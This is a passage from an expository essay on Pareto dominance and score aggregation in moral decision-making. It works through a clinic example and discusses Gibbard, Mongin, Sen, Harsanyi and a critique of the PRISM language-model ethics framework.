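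In the clinic example, A's place on the front is less secure than it seems. If the welfare evaluator had given A 8 instead of 9, E would have matched it on welfare and beaten it on rights and fairness, so A would have been off the front. D's exclusion is more secure, because one of B's scores would have to fall by two points for D to join the front.

One remedy is a tolerance margin, which can make proposals either harder or easier to discard. With a cautious margin, the staff might discard a proposal only if another beats it by at least two points in every column. B leads D by one point in each, so D would stay and all five proposals would be on the list. The drawback is a longer list, which was already too long with many evaluators.

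A lenient margin lets the staff discard more proposals. They might discard a proposal if another is at most one point behind it on every score and more than one point ahead on at least one. E then eliminates A, because E is only one point behind on welfare and leads by two on rights and three on fairness. E also eliminates D, leaving B, C and E. That may be sensible if one point is within the welfare evaluator's usual error. But the staff can no longer claim that their discards gave up nothing. If the one-point difference was real, they have traded some welfare for rights and fairness without saying so.

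A lenient margin can even empty the list.

| Proposal | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 6 |

With a margin of one point, X eliminates Y because it leads by two points in the first column and trails by only one in each of the others. Y eliminates Z and Z eliminates X in the same way, forming a cycle that can't occur under ordinary dominance.

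Coarse scales act as hidden tolerance margins because they turn small differences into ties. Godfrey and colleagues note that the expected front gets smaller when many scores are repeated, because a proposal can tie on one score and still be dominated. Suppose the clinic's evaluators could only answer "low" (0 to 3), "medium" (4 to 6) or "high" (7 to 10). E would then be high on welfare, medium on rights and high on fairness. It would dominate A, B and D, leaving only C and E on the front. B's 6 on rights would no longer beat E's 4, because both are "medium". An evaluator shouldn't use both 4 and 6 if it can't reliably tell them apart, but if it can, the staff lose information that would have kept B on the front.

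If the errors are random, it is usually better to reduce them than to allow for them. The staff can ask the same evaluator to score the proposals several times, in a different order each time, and average the results. They can also use the spread of the scores to estimate how large a margin to use. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the evaluator makes every time.

### What a place on the front proves

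If the scores are right, a place on the front does prove something. Chomicki and colleagues show that every proposal on the front is the best one under some scoring function that never penalises a proposal for doing better. They build the function by dividing each proposal's scores by those of the proposal they want to win, and taking the lowest of the ratios. For A, which scores 9, 2 and 5, the function is

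f(x) = the lowest of welfare/9, rights/2 and fairness/5.

A gets 1, E gets 8/9, B 6/9, D 5/9 and C 3/9, so A wins. Conversely, if a proposal is the sole winner under a function of this kind, it must be on the front. The staff can therefore filter first and choose later without losing the winner.

But this is a very weak recommendation, because a place on the front shows only that some way of weighing the scores favours the proposal, whether or not anyone should weigh them that way. Under the function that favours A, raising the rights score above 2 can't make up for losing even one point of welfare. Few people would accept that once they saw it written down.

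An evaluator's sole favourite is always on the front, because no other proposal can match its score in that column. Suppose someone adds a proposal F that scores 0 on welfare, 10 on rights and 0 on fairness. F joins the front, although two of the three evaluators give it the lowest possible score. Anyone who can submit proposals can therefore get one onto the front by tailoring it to a single evaluator. If an evaluator has a bug or a strange prompt, its favourite also ends up on the front.

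A proposal on the front can also be worse, by a reasonable standard, than one the staff have discarded. Under the maximin rule, which ranks proposals by their lowest score, B comes first with 6, then D with 5, E with 4, C with 3 and A with 2. If the staff picked a survivor without much thought, three of the four possible picks would be worse than D by this standard. The filter guarantees only that each discarded proposal has a better one somewhere on the front, and for D, that is B. To benefit from discarding D, the staff must either choose B or have a reason for preferring one of the others.

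By total score, though, every survivor is better than D, which has the lowest total of the five. A random draw from the front also gives higher average scores than D on welfare (6.5 against 5), rights (5.25 against 5) and fairness (5.75 against 5). Someone who cares about averages might accept the draw, but someone who wants to avoid a very low score in any column would rather keep D.

### Why "undominated" doesn't mean "equally good"

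The Pareto extension rule, studied by the economist Amartya Sen, ranks one proposal above another if the first dominates the second, and otherwise declares a tie. It therefore treats two proposals as equally good when the evaluators disagree about them. In the clinic example, it ranks B above D and declares the other nine pairs tied.

Two proposals that each tie with a third don't necessarily tie with each other. E ties with B because the rights evaluator prefers B and the other two prefer E, and it ties with D for the same reason. But B is better than D on every score, so E can't be exactly as good as both. Chomicki and colleagues give a smaller example with the score pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0). The second pair ties with each of the others, yet the first dominates the third. They conclude that no single number assigned to each option can reproduce the dominance relation.

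The staff therefore can't treat the survivors as interchangeable. If they swap B for E and then E for D, treating each pair as equals, they end up with a proposal that every evaluator considers worse than B.

The rule also gives every evaluator a veto. E beats D by three points on welfare and three on fairness, but the two tie because E scores one point lower on rights.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that something like this is hard to avoid. His theorem concerns rules that combine rankings of at least three proposals and meet four requirements:

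- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every evaluator prefers one proposal to another, so does the rule (the Pareto condition).
- The rule's verdict on two proposals depends only on how the evaluators rank those two.
- If the rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it ranks X above Z.

Under any such rule, some group of evaluators forms an oligarchy. If all its members prefer X to Y, the rule ranks X above Y, whatever the other evaluators prefer. If even one member prefers X to Y, the rule can't rank Y above X, so each member has a veto. Under the Pareto extension rule the oligarchy includes every evaluator, while a rule that copies the welfare evaluator has an oligarchy of one. The last requirement allows ties to be intransitive, as they are between B, E and D. If ties must be transitive too, Arrow's theorem applies and the oligarchy has only one member, a dictator.

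The main step in the proof is easy to follow with three evaluators. Suppose we want a rule that lets any two evaluators who agree decide a comparison, and the three evaluators rank three proposals as follows:

| | Welfare | Rights | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Z | X | Y |
| Middle | X | Y | Z |
| Worst | Y | Z | X |

The welfare and rights evaluators prefer X to Y, so the rule ranks X above Y. The rights and fairness evaluators prefer Y to Z, so it ranks Y above Z. By the last requirement, it must then rank X above Z, although only the rights evaluator does. But the welfare and fairness evaluators both prefer Z to X, and the rule was supposed to let them decide that comparison, so no rule can meet all the requirements.

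More generally, if two groups can each decide every comparison, so can the evaluators who belong to both. The smallest group we can reach by taking such overlaps is the oligarchy. Suppose all the other evaluators together could overrule one of its members on some comparison. Gibbard's conditions imply that a group with this power over one pair has it over every pair, so the overlap between that group and the oligarchy would be a deciding group smaller than the oligarchy. No such group exists, so nobody can overrule a member.

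The staff can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of the requirements. They could use the sizes of the scores as well as the rankings, but this requires assumptions about what a point is worth. They could also let the verdict on two proposals depend on how the evaluators rank the others. If they keep all four requirements, they have to decide which evaluators get a veto, and giving it to more of them will produce more ties.

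### PRISM: a Pareto method without a dominance test

Developers of AI systems sometimes refer to Pareto optimality without running any such test. *PRISM* (Diamond, 2025) describes a framework that answers moral questions by prompting a language model to adopt seven perspectives: survival, emotional, social, rational, pluralistic, narrative-integrated and nondual (which sees no boundary between oneself and others). Diamond derives them from a theory of how people learn to override their reflexes, and hopes that together they cover the range of human moral thinking.

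The framework has five phases:

1. The model answers the question from each perspective separately and lists its assumptions.
2. It combines the seven answers into one.
3. It reviews the combined answer from each perspective, and labels any serious conflict critical, high, moderate or low.
4. It suggests changes ("mediations") that would reduce the conflicts.
5. It writes a final answer using the original perspectives, the first combined answer and the suggested changes.

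The prompts sensibly use numbers instead of names for the perspectives, so that a word like "survival" doesn't influence the model beyond the description that goes with it. The record of assumptions and conflicts is also useful because it shows readers the objections from each perspective.

The Pareto part of the framework is an instruction in the second and fifth phases. It tells the model to combine the perspectives "using the Pareto Optimality Principle", to maximise each one's priorities and to avoid making any of them disproportionately worse off. The prompts don't ask the perspectives to score alternative answers, and no step checks whether one answer dominates another. The model produces one combined answer and then one final answer. The perspectives criticise the combined answer, but no prompt asks them whether the final answer is better, so the procedure wouldn't reveal it if the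 combined answer dominated the final one.

A real test would be easy to add. The seven perspectives could score the first answer, the final answer and a few alternatives, and a short program could check whether any answer dominates another. The results above suggest that it would usually find few dominated answers. If the seven scored two answers at random, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance that one dominated the other. With 20 answers there would be about three dominated pairs on average, so at least 17 answers would usually stay on the front. Since all seven perspectives run on the same underlying model, their scores would probably be correlated, and that alone might shorten the front.

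Diamond overstates what Pareto optimality does when he writes that it "explicitly forbids tradeoffs in which one objective benefits only at the expense of another". Any change from one proposal on the clinic's front to another is a trade-off of this kind. Going from B to A gains three points of welfare and loses four of rights and one of fairness, and both proposals are Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality rules out a proposal only if another would improve at least one objective without worsening any other. It doesn't determine which objectives should gain or lose when no such improvements are left.

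Perhaps Diamond has in mind a different rule, which accepts a change only if it makes no perspective worse off. This rule protects everyone, but only relative to the starting point. If the clinic currently uses D, the rule allows only a change to B. If it currently uses A, the rule allows no change, so the rights score stays at 2 and the clinic keeps breaking promises to patients.

He also claims that Pareto principles "guarantee no tradition's core demands are neglected or suppressed". Proposal A is a counterexample, because it is on the front but does very badly by the rights evaluator's standard. F, with two scores of 0, is a more extreme one. To protect every tradition, the staff would need a minimum score for each, or a rule that gives special weight to the lowest score. The prompt's instruction not to make any perspective "disproportionately" worse off is closer to what Diamond wants,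 but it requires judging the size of gains and losses, which dominance doesn't measure.

Diamond acknowledges in the same passage that Pareto methods produce a set of options, and that choosing between them requires "further articulation of stakeholder values, cultural contexts, or situational constraints". In PRISM, the language model makes that choice when it writes the combined answer. Diamond says the perspectives most relevant to a question naturally gain more influence, without anyone setting weights. The model is therefore still weighting the perspectives, but in a way nobody can inspect.

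In one of his examples, he asks PRISM whether the United States should have vaccine mandates and demands a definite yes or no. There are only two proposals, and if one perspective prefers "yes" and another prefers "no", both are on the front. Pareto optimality then doesn't determine which to choose, so whatever answer PRISM gives comes from the model's own weighing of the perspectives.

PRISM may still give better answers than a single prompt. In an example about minimising hospital waiting, GPT-4o's answer focused on scheduling and resources, while PRISM's also covered patients' anxiety and the strain on staff. Diamond offers such comparisons as illustrations and leaves larger tests for later. If the improvement is real, it is probably because the seven perspectives add considerations that one prompt misses and the mediation step produces better compromises, just as the clinic gained when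 somebody thought of B.

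## When unanimous approval misleads

The clinic's staff discarded D because all three evaluators scored B higher, assuming that whatever every evaluator prefers is better. This assumption faces three main objections: evaluators may agree for incompatible reasons, the weight a moral theory deserves may depend on the option it is judging, and the unanimous preference may concern a choice that belongs to one person.

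### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose two evaluators judge a project whose value depends on whether some fact holds. Both score doing nothing at 0.

| | Probability that the fact holds | Value if it holds | Value if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −3 | +0.6 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.1 | −3 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a project's value depends on whether some fact holds. Evaluator 1 gives the fact a probability of 0.9 and values the project at 1 if it holds and −3 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. Evaluator 2 gives the fact a probability of 0.1 and has the two values swapped, so also expects 0.6. Both approve, so the project dominates doing nothing. But the average of their values is −1 whether or not the fact holds, so the project scores −1 when their probabilities and values are averaged.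 If the evaluators shared a probability for the fact, evaluator 1 would approve only if it were above 0.75 and evaluator 2 only if it were below 0.25, so they would never both approve.

People can unanimously approve a proposal while disagreeing about both what it will do and what they want it to do. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper he wrote in 1997. His main example is a proposed bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a richer, fast-changing neighbour. One group supports the bridge because it expects the old way of life to be swept away. Everyone else supports it because they expect a little more convenience and no other change. Each group wants an outcome that the other believes won't happen. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident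 of winning.

Mongin's argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who ranks the unanimously preferred option higher on the group's behalf should have a reason to do so.
2. The mere fact that people prefer an option isn't such a reason.
3. The reasons must come only from what the individuals prefer and why they prefer it.

The second and third premises imply that only the individuals' own reasons can support the group's ranking. When those reasons conflict, the premises don't determine which should prevail, so the agreement doesn't establish whether the project is good or bad.

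The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Most people would let two adults bet against each other on a horse, although they can't both be right about the odds, because it seems enough that both want the bet. Mongin himself treats political decisions separately, because what citizens decide together may have authority whatever their reasons. But the clinic's staff consult the evaluators to find out which proposal is better, not to let them settle their own affairs, so it matters whether the evaluators' reasons are compatible.

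Mongin thinks spurious unanimity can also occur when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" like the first effect but dislike the second, because they expect the poor to make political demands once they are better off. The "sentimentalists" like the second and dislike the first. Each group supports the bridge because it thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other.

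This case seems less troubling. If the cynics value the two effects at +3 and −1, and the sentimentalists value them at −1 and +3, each effect averages +1, so the bridge still has a positive total. When everyone agrees on the facts, averaging two positive totals always gives a positive total. The group may struggle to publish a coherent reason for the bridge, but its members' combined values support it. In the first example they don't, so disagreement about facts is the more serious problem.

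It also limits how a group can combine its members' views. Suppose the group gives evaluator 1's values a weight of w and evaluator 2's a weight of 1 − w. The project is worth 4w − 3 if the fact holds and 1 − 4w if it doesn't. For any w from 1/4 to 3/4, neither number is positive, so the group can't approve the project, whatever probability it assigns to the fact. To satisfy the Pareto condition, it would have to give one evaluator's values more than three quarters of the weight and largely adopt that evaluator's belief.

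Over a wide enough range of options, this leads to an impossibility theorem. If the evaluators differ in both beliefs and values, and the group maximises expected value, the group can satisfy the Pareto condition only by copying one evaluator's probabilities or one evaluator's values. It cannot satisfy a stronger form of the condition at all. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, list results of this kind going back to a 1979 paper by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser.

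### Respecting only some agreements

One repair is to respect unanimity only when the evaluators share the beliefs or values behind it. Mongin considers a version that requires both, so the evaluators must agree on which events are more likely and which outcomes are better. This avoids the impossibility theorem, because the proof depends on at least one spurious agreement. But he rejects this version too, because people can share a belief that an observer could detect is wrong.

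His counterexample uses an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white and the rest black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew black says 90%, and someone who drew white says 10%. If both say 10%, any average of their answers is also 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. If the two people hear each other's answers, they can make the same inference and change their estimates to 100%. Agreement is therefore more trustworthy after evaluators have shared what they know.

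A less demanding repair, which Kurata and Nakamura credit to Eric Danan and colleagues, requires only shared values. The group must respect a unanimous preference between two options if the evaluators rank all the relevant outcomes the same way. Suppose both evaluators value the project at +1 if the fact holds and −3 if it doesn't, and give the fact probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Their expected values are +0.6 and +0.2, and any probability between theirs also gives a positive result, so the group can respect their agreement without deciding whose probability is right. The urn remains a problem because two people with the same values can still have different private information.

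Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu proposed a test that also allows some difference in values. Each evaluator recalculates the proposal's expected value using the other evaluators' beliefs, and the agreement counts only if everyone still approves. In the first example, evaluator 2's probability would give evaluator 1 an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.6, so the agreement fails the test.

Some welfare economists go further and take only values from the individuals. They want whoever acts for the group to form a probability from all the relevant information. Mongin objects that they don't explain how to do this. In the clinic, that may be a reason to ask a doctor or a statistician about the facts before asking a moral evaluator for a score.

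### Evaluators who reserve judgement

So far each evaluator has given a single probability. A more cautious evaluator may give a range, and judge one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every probability in that range. If this holds for some probabilities but not others, the evaluator may be unable to compare the options. The ordinary Pareto condition then does not apply, even if everyone else has a clear preference.

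Kurata and Nakamura add a condition called Pareto∗, which also covers these evaluators. If no evaluator judges X to be at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either. An evaluator might not make that judgment because they think Y is better or because they can't tell.

This seemingly modest condition leads to a severe impossibility. Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which both value at 0. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one possible state of the world, and −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob in the other. Both think the first state's probability is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, Ann expects 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−70) = 10 from the reform, and at 0.2 Bob expects the same. Neither can therefore say that the status quo is at least as good, so under Pareto∗ the group can't either. But the reform's average value is −20 in both states, so a group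 that weights Ann and Bob equally must prefer the status quo.

This is spurious unanimity again, although Ann and Bob have exactly the same beliefs. Each reserves judgement because of a different part of the range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if the individuals' values are varied enough, the group can give weight to more than one person's values only if those people all hold the same single probability, not just the same range of probabilities.

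Applying Pareto∗ only when the evaluators rank the relevant outcomes in the same way gives a positive result. The group must then keep a range of probabilities. For every way of picking one probability from each evaluator's range, the group's range must include some weighted average of those picks. Suppose Ann and Bob both value the reform at 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it breaks even when the first state has a probability of 0.7. Ann's range for that probability is 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3, so Ann can't decide and Bob rejects the reform. If the group used only Ann's 0.8, it would endorse a reform that neither of them endorses. The rule prevents this because the group's range must also include a probability between Bob's 0.3 and Ann's 0.6, where the reform does worse than break even. The group's range must also include any probability that every evaluator finds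 plausible.

In a second paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) consider people who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own values, so each person has a set of possible value scales. Here Pareto∗ doesn't lead to dictatorship if there are two outcomes that every scale ranks in the same order. For every way of picking one scale from each person, the group must keep a scale that is a weighted sum of those picks, much as in John Harsanyi's theorem about people with settled values. This result probably differs from the earlier impossibility because, when people agree on the probabilities, a disagreement about facts can't cancel out a disagreement about values.

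If an evaluator could answer "I can't compare these", the clinic's staff would need every evaluator to say that another proposal is at least as good before they could safely discard one. Suppose they instead counted that answer as "no objection", and discarded a proposal whenever one evaluator preferred another and nobody thought the other worse. If the first evaluator prefers X to Y, the second prefers Y to Z, the third prefers Z to X, and none of them can compare any other pair, then X eliminates Y, Y eliminates Z and Z eliminates X. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, rejects the principle behind such eliminations because it produces cycles.

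### When credences depend on the option

Some rules for choosing under moral uncertainty multiply each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and add up the results. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that these credences should depend on the situation, so that a theory that needs long calculations gets less weight when there is no time to do them. They let the adjustment differ between options and prove that the aggregate can then violate the Pareto condition.

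In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room holds insulin, which is very scarce because the country is under blockade, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, the robot follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. In this case, there is a rule about saving the patient but none about insulin.

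| | Credence for left | Score of left | Credence for right | Score of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The starting credences are 0.6 and 0.4. Because the robot has little computing power, Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever it relies on calculation, then rescale the credences to sum to 1. Both theories have to calculate the value of the left room, so rescaling returns their credences to 0.6 and 0.4. Only act utilitarianism has to calculate the value of the right room, so its credence there falls from 0.6 to 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13. Both theories prefer the left room by one point, but the right room gets the higher average.

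The general proof needs two conditions:

- **Inter-theoretic responsiveness:** if one theory's score for option a is higher than another theory's score for option b, there are some credences, possibly different for a and b, under which the rule ranks a above b.
- **Context surjectivity:** for any set of credences, some context turns the starting credences into exactly that set.

Suppose every theory scores option b above option a, but theory u scores a higher than theory v scores b. By the first condition, some credences put a ahead. If the rule uses weighted averages, for example, we can put nearly all the credence on u when scoring a and nearly all of it on v when scoring b. The averages will then be close to u(a) and v(b), so a will score higher. By the second condition, some context produces those credences. In that context the rule ranks a above b, although every theory scores b higher.

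Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a larger share of male applicants than female applicants. In their telling, every department admitted a larger share of women, but women applied more often to the departments that rejected most people. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to departments, and the credences to the shares of applicants who applied to each one. The right room gets most of its average from the theory that gives high scores, just as men's overall admission rate came mostly from the departments with high admission rates.

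Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation shows the limits of aggregation that ignores context, and isn't a defect. But the comparison with Berkeley suggests that the aggregation is at fault. Just as the overall admission rates didn't show that any department favoured men, the robot's averages don't show that the right room is better by either theory's standard. If the robot used the same credences for both rooms, the left room would score exactly one point higher, whatever those credences were.

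The result also depends on where each theory's scale starts. If we add one point to both of act utilitarianism's scores, the left room still scores one point higher under that theory. But the left room's average rises to 2.8 and the right room's only to 2.74, so the left room now ranks higher. If the credences were the same for both rooms, adding a constant would raise both averages equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

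The adjusted credences also can't be probabilities that a theory is correct, because those wouldn't depend on which room the robot is considering. Szabo and Modgil have more freedom to adjust them because they treat credences as shares of public support, adjusted for how suitable each theory is. Still, when a theory's forecast is unreliable, it seems better to correct the score that depends on it than to adjust the credence. Suppose doubts about the blockade halve the value of saving the insulin, so that the left room scores 0.5 and 2. With the original credences, the left room averages 1.1 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. This doesn't violate the Pareto condition, because two-level utilitarianism now prefers the right room.

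Szabo and Modgil's underlying worry still applies despite this criticism. Both theories favoured the insulin because both relied on the same doubtful forecast, that the blockade would continue. Their agreement is little evidence that the forecast is right, and a filter that uses only the scores would still discard the right room.

### The Paretian liberal

Unanimity can also conflict with rights even when nobody is mistaken. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule can satisfy the Pareto condition for every possible combination of preferences and also give people a minimal right to decide personal matters. According to *Rights and Social Choice* (2008), any rule will in some situations either deny somebody any rights at all or accept an option even though everyone prefers another available one.

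Sen's example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy even more making Prude read it.

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

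Prude gets to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd likewise gets to decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition ranks "Prude" above "Lewd". These rankings form a cycle, so whichever option the rule picks, another ranks above it.

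Robert Nozick and others have replied that a right gives a person control over his own choices, not over part of a social ranking. Prude leaves the book alone, Lewd reads it, and nobody needs to rank the outcomes. This removes the cycle but not the conflict with the Pareto condition, because Lewd ends up reading the book when both would have preferred Prude to read it. People who accept this reply have to accept that letting people choose can lead to such outcomes.

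Another reply is that Prude and Lewd can waive their rights by contract. Prude promises to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both prefer this to what would happen otherwise. In a summary of the example quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), G. A. Cohen calls this their "joint first preference", though Prude would prefer that nobody read the book. A real contract would answer the charge that anyone's rights had been violated. But Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would like to, so enforcing the contract might mean checking what people read in private. And if the two haven't made the contract, nobody else is entitled to impose its terms just because both would gain from it.

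Another option is to discount meddlesome preferences, which concern other people's private choices. Prude prefers not to read the book and Lewd prefers to read it, so if we count only what each wants for himself, Lewd should read it and no conflict arises. But it is difficult to decide which preferences are meddlesome. Discounting them also helps little when the evaluators represent moral standards. The clinic's welfare evaluator is supposed to assess what happens to other people, so excluding such concerns would leave it nothing to score.

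The agreement between Prude and Lewd is also spurious in Mongin's sense. Prude wants to read the book to keep it from Lewd, while Lewd wants Prude to read it to corrupt him. The conflict remains even if we allow for differences in how people see the options. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved a version of Sen's theorem for people who describe and understand the same events differently.

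For the clinic, the simplest protection is an evaluator that scores rights. In Sen's example, a third evaluator that scored how far Prude and Lewd each get to decide for themselves would give "Lewd reads it" the highest score, so "Prude reads it" would no longer dominate that option. Sen's theorem still holds, because the new evaluator can now block what Prude and Lewd both prefer. The protection works only if the evaluator knows about the right in question. The clinic's rights evaluator looks at promises, and might not notice that a proposal overrides a patient's wish to refuse treatment.

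### Asking for reasons before discarding a proposal

The staff should therefore ask for each evaluator's reasons and factual assumptions as well as the scores. Suppose they ask why B beats D. The welfare evaluator gave B a 6 because she assumed the patients who were given promises are the sickest, so reserving half the doses for them would do a lot of good. The fairness evaluator also gave B a 6, but he assumed those patients are a cross-section of the clinic's patients.

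These assumptions can't both be true. If the patients with promises are the sickest, the fairness evaluator would lower its score for B to 4. If they are a cross-section, the welfare evaluator would lower its score for B to 4. In either case, the new score is below the 5 that the same evaluator gave D, so B doesn't dominate D. D therefore belongs on the front, and the staff shouldn't have discarded it.

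To catch such cases, the staff can give all the evaluators the same description of the facts and ask for new scores. If a fact is uncertain, they can repeat the scoring under each plausible version and discard a proposal only if another dominates it in every version. Evaluators who know different things should share what they know before scoring, as the two people with the urn needed to. Before discarding a proposal, the staff should also ask whether it leaves a choice to someone entitled to make it.

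A language model's stated reason may not be what produced its score, so it is safer to change the assumption in the prompt and see whether the score changes. The staff need to do this only for proposals they are about to discard, and for each of those, one dominating proposal that passes the check is enough. In the clinic, that means rescoring B and D.

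## Choosing one proposal from the scores

Suppose the evaluators rescore B and D from the same description of the facts, and the scores don't change. D is then eliminated, and the staff have to choose among A, B, C and E. The table shows the results of seven rules that use the scores directly. Higher figures are better in every row except the shortfall row.

| Rule | A | B | C | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
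| Equal-weight sum | 16 | 18 | 16 | 20 | E |
| Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.6 | C |
| Weights 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 8.45 | 6.0 | 3.35 | 7.8 | A |
| Lowest score (maximin) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Largest shortfall from (9, 9, 8) | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Nash product from (2, 2, 2) | 0 | 64 | 14 | 72 | E |
| Nash product from (3, 3, 3) | not eligible | 27 | 0 | 25 | B |

Each of the four proposals wins under at least one rule, even though the evaluators' scores stay the same, so the choice of proposal depends largely on the choice of rule.

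### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each evaluator's score by a weight and adds up the results:

V(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₖsₖ(x).

The weights are zero or positive and usually add up to 1. The staff choose the proposal with the highest V.

Weights set how many points on one criterion make up for a point on another. With weights of 0.2 for welfare, 0.6 for rights and 0.2 for fairness, one point of rights makes up for three points of welfare. C is five points ahead of E on rights, which gives it a weighted lead of 3.0. It is nine points behind on welfare and fairness combined, which reduces that lead by 1.8, so C wins by 1.2.

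A weighted sum is easy to check, and it never chooses a dominated proposal if every weight is positive. But it assumes that a point means the same in every column. If the welfare evaluator marked out of 100 and the others out of 10, an equal-weight sum would choose A, with 97 points to E's 92. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a related weakness called fanaticism, in which a small group with strong opinions can determine the total.

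### Why no weighted sum picks B

Let r be the weight on rights, so the other two weights add up to 1 − r. E scores two points higher than B on both welfare and fairness, and two points lower on rights. Its weighted score therefore exceeds B's by 2(1 − r) − 2r = 2 − 4r, so E beats B whenever r is below 0.5.

C scores three points higher than B on rights, three lower on welfare and two lower on fairness. If r is the weight on rights, C's lead over B is at least 3r − 3(1 − r) = 6r − 3, which is zero or more when r is at least 0.5. B can never win alone, and it ties for first only when the weights are 0.5 on rights, 0.5 on welfare and 0 on fairness, which gives B, C and E a score of 6 each.

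To see why, suppose the staff drew lots, with a 60% chance of E and a 40% chance of C. The average scores would be 6 on welfare, 6 on rights and 6.4 on fairness, all at least as high as B's. The lottery's weighted sum is an average of E's and C's, so whatever the weights, at least one of those two must have a weighted sum at least as high as B's.

On a graph with one axis for each evaluator, B sits in a dent in the front, slightly behind the straight line from C to E. Changing the weights in a weighted sum can change which proposal wins, but C or E will always score higher than B. Staff who tried hundreds of weightings might therefore conclude that B was a poor proposal, although it is the only one that scores at least 6 with every evaluator.

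### Harsanyi's case for adding

This would matter less if there were a good reason to use only weighted sums. The economist John Harsanyi offered one in 1955, in a theorem with three premises:

1. Each evaluator ranks lotteries over the proposals by expected utility.
2. The group does too.
3. If every evaluator is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the evaluators' utilities, plus a constant. By the third premise, the group's utility for a lottery depends only on the evaluators' expected utilities. The other two premises imply that mixing two lotteries averages their utilities in the same proportions, both for each evaluator and for the group. A function that preserves all these averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant. A stronger Pareto condition ensures that no weight is negative.

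If the clinic's scores are utilities of this kind, every evaluator finds the 60–40 lottery between E and C at least as good as B, so the group should too. But a group that follows expected utility can't rank a lottery above both of its possible outcomes, so it must consider E or C at least as good as B. Anyone who thinks B is better than both has to reject one of the theorem's premises.

The second premise is probably the best candidate for rejection. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one dose. If the group is indifferent about which patient gets it, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing the dose to one of them. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of the theorem can reply that the evaluators should score the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome. In the clinic example, the fairness evaluator would then have to score the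 lottery between E and C as a proposal in its own right, and 6.4 might no longer be the right figure.

Another dispute is about what the utilities measure. In Harsanyi's theorem they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, numbers assigned to outcomes so that a person's ranking of lotteries matches the lotteries' probability-weighted averages. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Harsanyi claimed to have given utilitarianism a new foundation, and that Sen considered the theorems hardly relevant to it. The economist John Weymark joined Sen in objecting that a number describing choices between lotteries needn't measure how well somebody's life is going. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" has no independent, precise quantitative meaning that these utilities could fail to capture.

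The clinic's staff can at least test whether their scores are utilities in this sense. The welfare evaluator gave B a 6, halfway between A's 9 and C's 3, so she should be indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C. If she prefers B, her scores aren't von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify adding them.

Even if an evaluator passes the test, the theorem shows only that some weights exist, not which ones to use. Doubling all her utilities and halving her weight would leave the group's ranking unchanged, so her weight means little until somebody fixes the scale of her utilities.

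### Normalisation and proposals that don't win

Min-max normalisation is a common way to fix the scales. It gives each evaluator's lowest-scoring proposal 0 and the highest 1, and places the rest in proportion:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

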